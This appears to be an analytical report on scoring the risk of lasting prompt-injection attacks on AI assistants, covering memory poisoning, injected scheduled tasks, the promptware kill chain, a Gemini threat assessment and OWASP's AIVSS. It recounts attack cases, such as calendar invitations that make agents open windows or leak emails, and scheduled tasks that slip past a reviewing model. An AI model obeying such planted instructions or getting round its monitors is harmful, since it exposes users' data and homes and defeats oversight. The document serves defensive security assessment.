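Let p be the chance that an injection succeeds in one run of a legitimate task. The run then passes without a successful injection with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all n of them pass safely with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance of a successful injection per run, p, is 1% and the task runs once a day, the chance of at least one successful injection in 90 days is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 59.5%. That chance is 26% after 30 days and 97% after a year. If p is 0.1%, the 90-day chance is 8.6%.

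The value of p depends on how often a run includes hostile text and how often that text works. For example, p would be 1% if one run in 50 included a hostile email and half of those emails succeeded. How often runs include hostile text is unknown, so the 1% is an assumption chosen to show the effect of repetition.

Independence between runs is also an assumption, and it doesn't hold in practice. The same email may still be in the mailbox tomorrow, and a model that ignored it today will probably ignore it again. The same applies to a planted memory. In OpenClaw's heartbeat, text from one run may also remain in the context of the next.

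The attacker's skill also correlates the outcomes of the runs. In the email experiments, Zhang and colleagues tried seven other attack methods against Sonnet 4.6, and none achieved a full success. Their own method achieved 71.4% in background runs. A user whose attackers all use the older methods may face a p close to zero every day, while a user targeted by a better attacker faces a high p.

Averaging p across such users gives a misleading answer. Suppose half of all assistants have a p of 2% and the other half have a p of zero. The average is 1%, but after 90 daily runs the chance of at least one success is 84% for the vulnerable half and zero for the rest. Across all assistants it is about 42%, below the 59.5% that the formula gives for a p of 1%.

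A more general version of the formula gives each run its own chance of success, given that every earlier run passed safely:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This version doesn't assume that runs are independent. If a long series of safe runs is evidence that the assistant resists the attacks it meets, the probabilities for later runs fall and 59.5% is too high. They rise if attackers change their text until something works. A model update can also change p for every user at once. The simple formula is still useful for comparing a weekly task with an hourly one, but a scorer shouldn't present its result as a forecast.

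### How often an injected instruction comes into play

Once an injection has succeeded, a different count matters, namely how many times the attacker's instruction can influence the agent before somebody detects it. The count starts with the session in which the injection arrived. If the user opens s sessions a day and detection takes T days, there are sT later sessions. A fraction r of these retrieve the planted memory, which adds rsT occasions. If an injected task runs f times a day, it adds fT more. The expected total is:

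N = 1 + rsT + fT

Suppose a user opens four sessions a day, one in ten retrieves the planted memory, the injected task runs daily, and detection takes 30 days. Then N = 1 + 12 + 30 = 43 occasions, compared with one for an attack without a standing capability. If the task runs hourly, f is 24 and N rises to 733. If the task runs daily but the user detects the problem after three days, N is about five. Everything except the first occasion is proportional to T, so faster detection reduces the contributions of memory and schedules by the same proportion.

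The value of r depends on the memory design and on what the user asks about. It is 1 in a product that loads every stored memory into every session. If a model selects which memories to load, results from Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that r is near 0.9 for related requests and well below 0.2 for unrelated ones.

The term fT is correct only if the instruction is present in every scheduled run, as it is when an injection wrote the task's instructions. If the task is legitimate and only sometimes loads the planted memory, f must be multiplied by the share of runs that load it. Runs that only read new email belong in the calculation of P, because they are chances for another injection.

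N counts the occasions on which something harmful could happen, including those when new data has arrived or the user has granted new permissions. An N of 43 doesn't mean that the attack is 43 times as severe. The agent may ignore the instruction on most occasions, as models often did with planted memories when the request was unrelated. Copying the same mailbox 30 times does little more damage than copying it once, apart from the new messages, while one occasion is enough to send a large payment.

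### Why deleting one copy may not end the compromise

The formula for N adds memory and schedules as if they were separate, but an attacker can use each to restore the other. *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*, an early 2026 report by security researchers at Zenity Labs, demonstrates half of such a loop. An injection in a document caused OpenClaw to add a chat channel that the attacker controlled. The attacker then used this channel to have the agent create a scheduled task in Windows.

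Every two minutes, the task changed SOUL.md, which describes the agent's identity and limits. OpenClaw loads this file in every interaction, and the new text directed the agent to fetch further instructions from the attacker's server. Closing the chat channel therefore didn't end the attacker's influence.

If a user had deleted the hostile text from SOUL.md, it would have returned within two minutes. If the user had deleted only the Windows task, the remaining text could have led the agent to fetch an instruction to recreate the task. To clean up safely, the user would have to stop the agent, remove both the text and the task, and then restart the agent. A list of the agent's own schedules might not have shown the task, because it belonged to the operating system. Zenity Labs also used the agent to install conventional remote-control software, after which removing the text and the task would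 not have been enough.

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes how an email summarised in an assistant's memory can lead to a harmful recurring job. A stranger's email recommends a daily health check for the computer and includes a web address. The assistant saves a summary of the email in its memory. Days later, the owner asks it to set up the health check from that email, and the assistant creates a recurring job that contacts the stranger's address. OpenClaw reserves its scheduling tool for the owner, but this restriction doesn't prevent the attack because the owner did make the request. The owner approved a health check without knowing where the address came from.

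Maloyan and Namiot traced this route through the source code of one OpenClaw version. Their paper describes a threat and a defence but leaves measuring attack success to later work, so it shows that the software permits the route but not how often a model would follow it. The scenario also shows why a memory's provenance matters when the assistant creates a task. The owner needs to know that provenance most, and an approval screen that shows only the task's name and time leaves it out.

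Planted text can also renew itself without a schedule. *Zombie Agents* (2026) considers agents whose working memory holds a limited amount of text and drops the oldest part as new text arrives. The planted text tells the agent to write it out again at every step, so it never becomes old enough to be dropped. This works only if the model follows that instruction, whereas a timer outside the agent can restore a file without relying on the model.

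The T used to calculate N therefore has to run until someone has removed the last copy that can restore the others. Ending it on the day the user first notices something is often too early.

### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain divides an attack into stages so that defenders can see where they might stop it. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, apply the idea to what they call promptware, meaning text, images or sound that make an application's language model carry out malicious activity. Their chain has seven stages:

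1. Initial access: the attacker's instruction enters the model's context through prompt injection.
2. Privilege escalation: the instruction gets the model past its safety training or other restrictions, often called jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the compromised model looks for the data and tools it can reach.
4. Persistence: the instruction survives beyond one run.
5. Command and control: the attacker sends new instructions to the compromised application.
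6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, applications or users.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets what they wanted, such as data or money.

Attacks can skip stages or combine them. The paper reviews 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. According to its abstract, at least 21 crossed four or more stages, but its breakdown adds up to 22, with 13 at four stages and nine at five. None crossed six or seven. None of the three attacks from 2023 crossed four or more stages, compared with seven of 12 from 2024 and 15 of 21 from 2025 and January 2026.

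The researchers selected prominent cases, many of them demonstrations, so the increase shows that people have found longer attacks but doesn't show that such attacks have become more common in practice. It is still relevant to scoring, because an assessor who looks only at the first injection and its immediate effect misses the middle of the attack, where standing capabilities matter most.

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two main forms of persistence. In the retrieval-dependent form, hostile text stays in an email or a document until a request makes the assistant retrieve it. In the retrieval-independent form, the text is in the assistant's memory and loads in every session. Their overview of the 36 cases never describes a schedule as the means of persistence.

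A schedule makes both forms stronger. If a daily task reads the mailbox, the assistant can read a hostile email without the user asking it to. A timer can also start a session that loads a planted memory, even if the user hasn't opened the assistant for a week.

Command and control is possible only after persistence, and only two of the 36 cases achieved command and control through prompts alone. In the first, from October 2024, stored memories made ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new commands from web pages that the attacker could edit. In such an attack, the attacker could use the 43 occasions in the example above for different purposes. They could spend the first week collecting information and decide later what to do with it.

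### How strong is the evidence on injected schedules?

The Zenity report is one of two published demonstrations from early 2026 in which injected instructions ended up in something that OpenClaw runs repeatedly. The other is in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, and is reproduced in the public database PromptRiskDB. In that demonstration, researchers got instructions into the file that lists OpenClaw's heartbeat tasks, directing the agent to fetch a to-do list from their server and carry it out. They didn't need to create a new schedule, because the heartbeat already existed and the agent could edit its task list.

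MITRE (2026) also investigated other OpenClaw cases from the same period, including the takeover of agents exposed to the internet and a poisoned add-on in a public registry. An attacker who gets into an agent in any of these ways could then use whatever scheduling the agent has.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) appear to have run the only controlled test of injected scheduled tasks, in *When Context Gets Root*. They studied programming agents that read files from a project under the attacker's control. In four of the six products they examined, the agent could create a scheduled task itself. When the task ran, the software presented the task's stored text to the model as a message from the user. Models learn to trust user messages more than file contents, so the attacker's text gained authority, as a poisoned memory does when it returns in the system prompt.

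The researchers tested scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code with 13 harmful goals, such as stealing a password-like key or deleting a database. The attacks achieved all 13 goals in each product. When the researchers instead left hostile instructions in an ordinary project file and used three older attack methods, Claude Code and Codex carried out none of the goals and Qwen Code carried out one. In two of the three products, the scheduled attacks succeeded even though a separate model was reviewing the agent's actions.

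These results are strong evidence that a scheduled task can hide the origin of an instruction, but weaker evidence of how reliably the attack works. In the paper's main experiment, the researchers allowed up to ten attempts per goal, so a goal that succeeded on the tenth attempt would count the same as one that succeeded on the first. They report no success rate per attempt for scheduled tasks. Programming agents also differ from consumer assistants. In Claude Cowork, for example, the user reviews a proposed task before it takes effect, although the health-check scenario shows how a hostile detail could pass that review.

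Studies of delayed attacks don't fill the gap. In *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)*, Atta, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) ran 1,700 tests on five models and report that up to 49% of the attacks succeeded on the less protected ones. The attacks used memory, retrieved documents and tools, and were triggered by things like a keyword or an event. Their success rate is weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed if its instruction ran every morning instead of waiting for a trigger.

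There is therefore much less evidence on schedules than on memory. Researchers have published success rates for each stage of a memory attack, on several models and with hundreds of test cases. The evidence on injected schedules consists of two demonstrations on one assistant, a route traced through source code and a test of three programming agents. No published study appears to have measured how often a hostile email leads ChatGPT, Claude Cowork or Gemini Spark to create or alter a scheduled task. An assessor can read f from the product's settings and estimate T from how often somebody reviews the list of tasks, but has to guess the probability that an injected task gets onto that list.

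## How did a risk assessment of Gemini's assistants rate lasting attacks?

An assessor without measured success rates can still judge how hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) did this in *Invitation Is All You Need!* for three Google products that run on Gemini: the web app, the mobile app and the voice-controlled Google Assistant. They attacked the live products through their own accounts and used a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) to rate each threat. They rated a lasting attack through Gemini's memory no higher than a similar attack that ended with the session.

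### A method from the car industry

Car engineers have long analysed hazards, the ways a fault could hurt someone. According to *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), Ward and colleagues extended this practice to deliberate attacks. *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (2025) dates their work to 2013. ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle security, later adopted a similar structure.

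*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes the steps in the standard. The assessor lists what needs protection, works out how an attacker could damage it, and rates the impact of the damage and the feasibility of each attack path. The two ratings together give a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard does not prescribe how to rate feasibility, but one of its examples adds up points for preparation time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment.

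Nassi and colleagues used these five factors and added a sixth, user interaction. They also rewrote the impact levels to fit a private person who uses an assistant to read email, manage a calendar and control home devices.

### The scales and the risk table

Each likelihood factor gets 0 to 3 points, with more points for an easier attack, and the average determines the likelihood. The last two columns show the points for a typical attack in the study, first without and then with the researchers' proposed defences.

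| Factor | Earns 3 points | Earns 0 points | Without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone | Tools that only threat actors own | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | A layman | A group of data scientists | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | About once a year | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | Nothing, or public information | How the assistant is built | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | Under a day | Under a year | 3 | 0 |
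| User interaction | None | Extensive, such as supplying personal details | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | | 2.5 | 1.17 |

Knowledge gets 2 points because the attacker needs the victim's email address. The paper's summary table appears to list it as 3, which would raise the average to 2.67. Either average falls in the "very likely" band, which starts at 2.4. The lower bands are "likely" from 1.8, "moderately likely" from 1.2, "unlikely" from 0.6 and "very unlikely" below 0.6.

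Impact has five levels, from negligible to critical, in four areas:

- **Financial:** A loss under $100 is minor, and one over $10,000 is critical.
- **Operational:** The level depends on how hard it is to undo the change. Turning a light back on is minor, while losing an account to the attacker is critical.
- **Safety:** This area includes mental health. Disinformation is minor, offensive messages are moderate, an opened window that could let in a burglar is severe, and a threat to life is critical.
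- **Privacy:** Learning which town the user is in is moderate, stealing calendar events is severe, and stealing emails or recording the user live is critical.

The highest of the four levels becomes the impact of the threat. The assessor then looks up the risk:

| Likelihood | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very High | Critical |
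| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very High |
| Moderately likely | Very Low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Low |

### Five classes and 14 scenarios

In these assistants, a main model plans the work and passes parts of it to specialised agents, such as those for the calendar and home devices. Most of the attacks began with a calendar invitation with a hostile instruction in its title. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent read the title and the instruction entered the session. In several attacks, the instruction took effect only after the user's next ordinary reply, which helped it get around a rule against one agent starting another.

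| Class | What the hostile text does | Scenarios, with risk before and after the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes Gemini's replies in the current session | Offensive speech (High, Low); spam (Medium, Very Low); phishing (Very High, Medium) |
| Permanent memory poisoning | Enters Gemini's saved information about the user | Disinformation (Low, Very Low) |
| Tool misuse | Makes the agent that read it misuse its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar events (Medium, Very Low) |
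| Automatic agent invocation | Sets off a different agent | Opening windows (Critical, Medium); turning on a boiler (High, Low); switching lights (High, Low) |
| Automatic app invocation | Opens an app on an Android phone | Downloading a file (Medium, Very Low); locating the user (High, Low); filming the user through Zoom (Critical, Medium); stealing meeting details (Very High, Medium); stealing emails (Critical, Medium); a worm that spreads by email (Critical, Medium) |

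The paper says it demonstrates all 14 attacks, but it describes new experiments for only 11. It presents phishing and the worm as further uses of techniques that worked, and takes the memory attack from earlier work. Brodt and colleagues later used the Zoom attack as an example of their promptware kill chain.

### The same promotion, with and without memory

In the spam scenario, a hostile invitation made Gemini recommend that the user invest in a crowdfunding project. The attack has the typical likelihood points from the table above, so it is very likely. The researchers rated the safety impact minor because unwanted promotion could have a minor psychological effect, and they rated the impact in the other three areas negligible. A very likely threat with minor impact has a Medium risk.

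Nassi, Cohen and Yair's example of a memory attack is almost the same promotion, except that a stored note tells Gemini to always recommend such a project. On the study's website, they credit the attack to security researcher Johann Rehberger. His demonstration, in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, used a document the user had asked Gemini to summarise. After the summary, an ordinary reply such as "yes" led Gemini to save false details about the user, and it repeated one when asked.

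The memory attack also gets six likelihood points and a rating of very likely. The paper gives conflicting ratings for its safety impact. The text rates it minor, which would make the risk Medium, but the summary table rates it negligible and lists the risk as Low. Medium is probably the right rating, because the paper's own scale uses disinformation as its example of a minor safety impact. A Medium rating would make the lasting promotion as risky as the passing one, while the published Low rating makes it less risky.

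Few of the scoring factors capture how long an attack lasts. The likelihood factors all measure how hard it is to make the attack work once. On the impact side, repeated bad recommendations could add up to a larger financial loss, but the scale sets no period over which to count losses. The operational scale comes closer because it rates how hard a change is to undo. But a planted note would count as minor, because it is easy to delete once the user knows about it. Discovering the note is harder, and no factor measures that difficulty.

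A memory attack can still get a high rating if it has a worse outcome. A stored note that led Gemini to send out emails would have critical impact, but stealing emails in a single session also has critical impact. For several other scenarios, the summary table lists "Context/Memory Poisoning" as one step in the attack, without separating context poisoning from memory poisoning. The rating depends on the outcome, whichever method the attacker used.

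Google had earlier reached a different view of how likely Rehberger's attack was. According to Embrace The Red, the company considered both likelihood and impact low. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual user could still be significant.

### What a schedule would change

The study didn't cover scheduled tasks, but its method can be applied to one. Suppose Gemini checks the user's calendar every morning without being asked. The attack then needs no user interaction, so the score for that factor rises from 2 to 3 and the average rises from 2.5 to 2.67. The threat was already rated very likely, so its risk rating stays the same.

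With the proposed defences in place, the same extra point raises the total from 7 to 8 and the average from 1.17 to 1.33, which moves the threat from unlikely to moderately likely. For email theft, this raises the risk from Medium to High. The method can therefore reflect that a schedule removes the need for a user, unless the likelihood is already in the top band. It can't reflect how often the task runs, because a weekly task and an hourly one both score 3 points.

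### What Google changed

The paper's headline finding is that 73% of the threats pose a High to Critical risk. However, its list gives 10 of the 14 threats such a rating (four Critical, two Very High and four High), which is 71%. The 73% may come from counting the Zoom attack twice, since the researchers carried it out through both an invitation and an email, which would make 11 of 15.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement printed in the paper, Google said it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injected instructions. It also said it had rerun the original attacks and many variations to check the fixes. Google called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had given it videos of them. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025)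 describes how some of these protections work for users. For example, Gemini may ask before it deletes a calendar event, and it notifies the user when it has blocked an attack.

The lower ratings in the paper don't measure the effect of these changes. They apply to a set of five defences that the researchers proposed, only partly the same as Google's:

1. Keep the working text of each agent separate.
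2. Check inputs and outputs with fixed rules.
3. Compare what the assistant does with and without the outside content, and ask the user if the results differ.
4. Require confirmation, or block certain actions, once outside content has entered the session.
5. Limit how many tools or agents one request can set off.

The fourth defence would counter memory attacks by stopping Gemini from changing its saved information after a tool has read outside content. This would prevent a stranger's email from adding a note to Gemini's memory, but it would also block some legitimate requests to remember something from a document.

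The researchers then assumed that an attacker would need a PhD-level specialist, a cluster of GPUs, knowledge of how the defences work and several months. Those assumptions produce the average of 1.17. Every threat became unlikely, and none had a risk above Medium. The risk fell only because attacks became less likely. The impact ratings did not change, because the defences are designed to prevent attacks.

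By design, the assessment leaves out measures that help after an attack, such as telling users what the assistant has done and letting them reverse it. This makes sense for an attack that opens a window, since the damage may follow within minutes. But early detection matters more for a planted memory, so the calculation omits one of the more useful defences against it.

### How much rests on judgement?

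The residual average is just below the 1.2 threshold. If an attacker needed a few weeks of preparation instead of several months, that factor would score one point and the threats would become moderately likely. The risk from the opened windows, the Zoom attack, the worm and the theft of emails or meeting details would return to High. Nobody ran an attack against the full set of proposed defences to see which estimate is more accurate.

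Averaging can also hide a serious obstacle when the other factors are easy. An attack that scores 3 on five factors and 0 on the sixth averages 2.5, so it is rated "very likely" even if the 0 is for an opportunity that comes about once a year. In the car standard's example, by contrast, needing more than a month to prepare is enough by itself to lower feasibility from high to medium, according to Breier and Hou's account of its points.

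Car security specialists have also had trouble with that scale. Breier and Hou cite an industry report of inconsistent results and of analysts interpreting "window of opportunity" in very different ways. They also rated one hardware attack under different assumptions about the attacker and about what was already public, and got every rating from very low to high.

Their point about public knowledge applies to the Gemini ratings. The first person to defeat a new defence may need months, but someone who copies a published method may need an afternoon. If the method works on an ordinary laptop, the copier's points return to roughly their level before the defence, until the vendor blocks the method. The assumed difficulty may also be too high for the first attacker. SecurityWeek reports that attacks that adapted to Gemini 2.0's defences succeeded more often in 16 of 24 cases.

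SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that the security company Miggo had used a calendar invitation to make Gemini reveal private meeting details when the user later made a normal request. According to Android Authority, Miggo's head of research said the attack worked despite the changes Google made after the earlier study. Google has since blocked this attack too. Its success counts against assuming that a bypass takes a GPU cluster and several months, though one case doesn't show that such attacks are likely.

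Bruce Schneier, a security expert, praised the study but doubted that defenders can block prompt injection in general. In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025), he called prompt injection a fundamental property of current language models. Google's position has moved closer to his. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that this isn't a problem you "solve" and move on from. He describes continual testing and new limits on how tools can be chained together. The limits resemble one of the researchers' proposals.

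The ratings are out of date because the study tested assistants built on older models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro. Google was already describing the defences of Gemini 2.5 in June 2025. The ratings also don't cover Spark or its scheduled tasks.

Even for the product it tested, the study's "very likely" means that an attack is easy to carry out, not that the average user will probably suffer one. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* described indirect prompt injection as "exceedingly rare" when the study came out. Both can be right, because few people may attempt an easy attack. The standard's word, "feasibility", would have caused less confusion. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an alternative, which is to have software generate attacks and measure how well they work, so that test results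 replace some of the judgement about difficulty.

### Threats that combine

Rating each threat also assumes that an assessor can consider them one at a time. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a flaw, since fixed, in which an injection could make Gemini send a user's saved information and location to an outside website. Even accurate saved information was at risk, because the browsing tool could send it out without asking the user. An assessor who rated memory and browsing separately could easily have missed this.

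The study links some of the attacks. Its diagram shows short-term context poisoning leading to the other four classes, and the worm both steals emails and sends new messages to the victim's contacts. But the worm has the same Critical rating as the theft of one person's emails. The scale has no level above Critical to reflect the additional victims, and it rates only the harm to a single user.

*Securing Agentic AI* (2025), a risk analysis of a network-monitoring agent, similarly argues that minor flaws can cause major disruption when combined with long-term memory, planning or tools. Its method still scores each threat. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) gives each attack step a CVSS score. Prompt injection and poor session management, which includes failing to clear old context, both get 7.5. An assessor with only these two scores can't tell what happens when an attacker uses one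 flaw after the other.

No independent group appears to have repeated the Gemini ratings, so it is unclear how closely two teams would agree. The closest later assessment of a personal assistant is *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), which studied a deployment of OpenClaw. *MATRA* first rates the impact of losing each asset, then estimates likelihood with attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal down into the steps that could achieve it. A tree can include a memory write as a step towards stealing emails, so the assessor doesn't have to treat it as a separate, minor threat. The tree also shows which routes a defence blocks. In the case study, restricting the agent's network access and permissions reduced the risk by limiting what a successful injection could reach.

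## How does the OWASP scoring system count memory and autonomy?

The Gemini study rated a memory attack by its outcome and had no factor for how long the attack lasts. AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, comes closer to having one. It raises a flaw's CVSS base score based on ten characteristics of the agent, including whether it has memory and whether it acts without approval.

The project released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). That version was still current in mid-2026, according to *AI Security* by the security company Spektion.

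### Ten factors on top of a CVSS score

OWASP argues that the same flaw does more harm in an agent than in ordinary software. Its example is a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email the data to a competitor.

The assessor rates ten factors as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full). The last two columns of the table give OWASP's ratings for two of its ten worked examples: a poisoned company database and an assistant whose goals an attacker gradually changes.

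| Factor | What it measures | Poisoned database | Changed goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without a person's approval | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tools | The range and power of the outside tools the agent can use | 0.5 | 0 |
| Language | How far natural language controls the agent | 1 | 1 |
| Context | How far surrounding data and signals drive its decisions | 1 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | How much its behaviour varies for the same input | 0.5 | 1 |
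| Opacity | How hard it is to trace why the agent acted | 1 | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeping memory or other state across sessions | 1 | 1 |
| Identity | Taking on different roles or permissions while running | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Working with or depending on other agents | 0.5 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Changing its own code, prompts or tool settings | 1 | 1 |
| **Sum** | | **7.5** | **6.5** |

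Autonomy and Persistence are the factors closest to standing capabilities. The rubric defines their levels as follows:

| Rating | Autonomy | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person is always involved before the agent acts | No memory |
| 0.5 | The agent acts alone only in non-critical or sandboxed work | Memory within a session only |
| 1 | The agent acts alone in production or critical systems | Long-term memory that lasts across sessions |

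### From ten ratings to one score

Two formulas turn the ratings into a score. B is the CVSS 4.0 base score, F is the sum of the ten factors, T is a threat multiplier and M is a mitigation factor:

Uplift = (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T

Score = (B + uplift) × M

The first term, 10 − B, is the gap between the base score and the top of the scale. The factors determine how much of that gap the uplift covers, from none when all ten are 0 to nearly all when all ten are 1.

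T is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97 because OWASP reasons that attacks on agents are often written in plain language, so turning a demonstration into a real attack takes little work.

M is 1 if protective measures are absent or weak, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong. The default is 1. The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place and assigns a severity rating using the same bands as CVSS.

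In the poisoned database example, a disgruntled employee with high privileges tampers with the database that a company's public relations agent consults for background. The agent then leaks internal information. The base score is 5.8, which is Medium, and there is no mitigation:

Uplift = (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 ≈ 3.06

Score = (5.8 + 3.06) × 1 ≈ 8.9

The score is High, just below Critical.

### How much memory changes the score

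If Persistence is 0 and everything else stays the same, the factor sum falls to 6.5 and the score to 8.4, which is still High. Without mitigation, a full point on any factor adds (10 − B) ÷ 10 × T to the score, or about 0.41 when the base score B is 5.8.

OWASP rates Persistence 1 in four of its ten examples. The table recalculates those scores with lower Persistence ratings.

| Example | Base | Persistence 1 | Persistence 0.5 | Persistence 0 |
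|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed goals | 2.1 | 7.1 (High) | 6.7 (Medium) | 6.3 (Medium) |
| Poisoned database | 5.8 | 8.9 (High) | 8.7 (High) | 8.4 (High) |
| Retained administrator credentials | 8.7 | 9.7 (Critical) | 9.6 (Critical) | 9.6 (Critical) |
| Compromised coordinating agent | 9.4 | 10.0 (Critical) | 9.9 (Critical) | 9.9 (Critical) |

Memory changes the severity band only in the example with the mildest flaw. With a base score of 9.4, all ten factors together can add at most 0.6. An organisation with two assistants that share a severe flaw therefore can't use the score to decide whether to fix the one with memory first. Any scale that ends at 10 has this problem to some degree, and a flaw that scores 9.4 is urgent anyway.

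In the credentials example, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session, and someone with an ordinary account gets the agent to use them. OWASP calls the retention of credentials the core vulnerability. The attack can't happen without it, yet setting Persistence to 0 lowers the score by only 0.1. A careful assessor would also revise the base score or close the finding, but the formula doesn't do this automatically, because it treats memory as amplifying a flaw even where the flaw depends on memory.

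When the base score is low, the final score depends mostly on the agent. A finding with a base of 0, meaning no impact, would still get 6.3 in an agent with a factor sum of 6.5. Nobody would normally score a harmless finding, but the same arithmetic raises the changed-goals example from 2.1 to 7.1.

OWASP advises that if the uplift is much larger than the base, the assessor should conclude that the deployment is the main source of risk and constrain it, for example by reducing autonomy, restricting tools or shortening memory retention. This is sensible, and in the changed-goals example, removing long-term memory does lower the band. Shortening retention wouldn't lower the Persistence rating, though, because any memory that lasts across sessions is rated 1, so the assessor could record that change only through M.

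The formula gives all ten factors equal weight. OWASP lists the most important factors for each type of risk, but the formula doesn't use the list. For memory manipulation, the listed factors are Persistence, Context and Opacity, yet a point for Identity counts as much as a point for Persistence.

Adding the factors also does not account for their combined effect. An assistant can follow a planted note for weeks without anyone approving it only if it has long-term memory and acts on its own. But at a base score of 5.8, Autonomy and Persistence each add 0.41, whether or not the other is present.

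### An insider instead of a hostile email

In the poisoned database example, the attacker is an insider with high privileges who carries out a complex attack from an internal network. Each of these three conditions lowers the base score. A stranger who plants a note by email needs neither the network access nor the privileges, so the same damage would normally get a higher base score.

The total score would then rise, but memory would account for less of it, even though far more people could attempt the attack. If the base were 8.0, for instance, a full point for Persistence would add 0.19 instead of 0.41.

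OWASP describes an email attack among its memory risks. An attacker sends emails with hidden instructions, and the system later retrieves them from the user's mailbox and treats them as trusted context. OWASP doesn't score this scenario, so assessors have no official example of how to score one of the most relevant threats to a personal assistant.

The changed-goals example is the closest substitute. An attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift the goals of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. But the attacker talks to the assistant directly, and the low base score of 2.1 reflects both a difficult attack and minor damage. In version 0.5, OWASP noted that assessors could change the ratings for difficulty and user interaction, because very basic injections sometimes work and can arrive in material the agent reads. The explanation in version 0.8 no longer includes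 this note.

The database example also counts the same poisoned store several times. OWASP rates the loss of integrity High because the agent's memory is "permanently corrupted", so the base score already reflects the memory. The store then raises four of the factors:

- Persistence is 1 because the poisoned database lasts across sessions.
- Context is 1 because the database is the agent's main source of context.
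- Opacity is 1 because the agent can't see where retrieved text came from.
- Self-modification is 1 because the agent supposedly changes its own knowledge by retrieving from the database.

The last rating doesn't fit the rubric, under which only agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate or run code, get a 1. In this scenario, the employee changed the database and the agent only read it. With Persistence and Self-modification both at 0, the score is 8.0. With all four factors at 0, it is 7.2, which is still High. The score would become Medium only if the factor sum fell from 7.5 to 2.5.

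### Where a schedule fits

None of the ten factors mentions schedules. Suppose a user sets up a daily task that reads the mailbox. If the assistant already acts without approval and has long-term memory, Autonomy and Persistence are both 1, so the new task might not change the score.

In other cases, the effect depends on the assessor. If the user normally approves every action but scheduled runs need no approval, Autonomy could rise from 0 to 1. A stored task could also count towards Persistence, whose definition covers any state kept across sessions, although the rubric mentions only memory. An assessor might raise Context because incoming email now drives the agent's decisions, or Self-modification because the agent can create tasks for itself. At a base of 5.8, the schedule could add anywhere from nothing, on a strict reading of the rubric, to about a full point on a generous one.

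Neither reading accounts for how often the task runs, so a daily task and an hourly one get the same score. OWASP recommends reassessing an agent after material changes. Its examples include new tools, models and memory stores, but not schedules.

### The missing steps in the Persistence rubric

OWASP defines Persistence as the ability to keep memory or state across sessions, but oddly gives a rating of 0.5 to memory that exists only within a session. Almost every chat assistant remembers what the user said earlier in a session, so turning off long-term memory only lowers the rating from 1 to 0.5. In the database example, this lowers the score from 8.9 to 8.7.

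Any memory that lasts beyond the session scores 1, whether it is a single preference the user entered in the settings, a store that the assistant fills by itself and loads into every conversation, or a database that serves a whole company. The rating doesn't depend on how a system writes and selects memories, although this made a large difference in the experiments on memory attacks.

A system that deletes memory entries after a day gets the same Persistence rating as one that keeps them forever, even though OWASP describes an attack on shared memory that works because entries never expire.

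OWASP's own examples also apply the Persistence factor in different ways. In an example about a fake video identity, it is 0 because the attack needs no memory. In one about a compromised software library, it is 0.5 because the back door lasts until somebody patches the library. The rating therefore sometimes describes the agent, sometimes what the attack needs, and sometimes how long the flaw lasts. It would be useful to know how long a planted memory lasts, but an assessor who follows the rubric won't record it.

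### Adding up ranks

The ratings 0, 0.5 and 1 are ordinal, meaning they rank agents without measuring the distance between them. Nothing shows that session memory is half as dangerous as long-term memory. The formula nevertheless adds and multiplies the ratings as if they were quantities.

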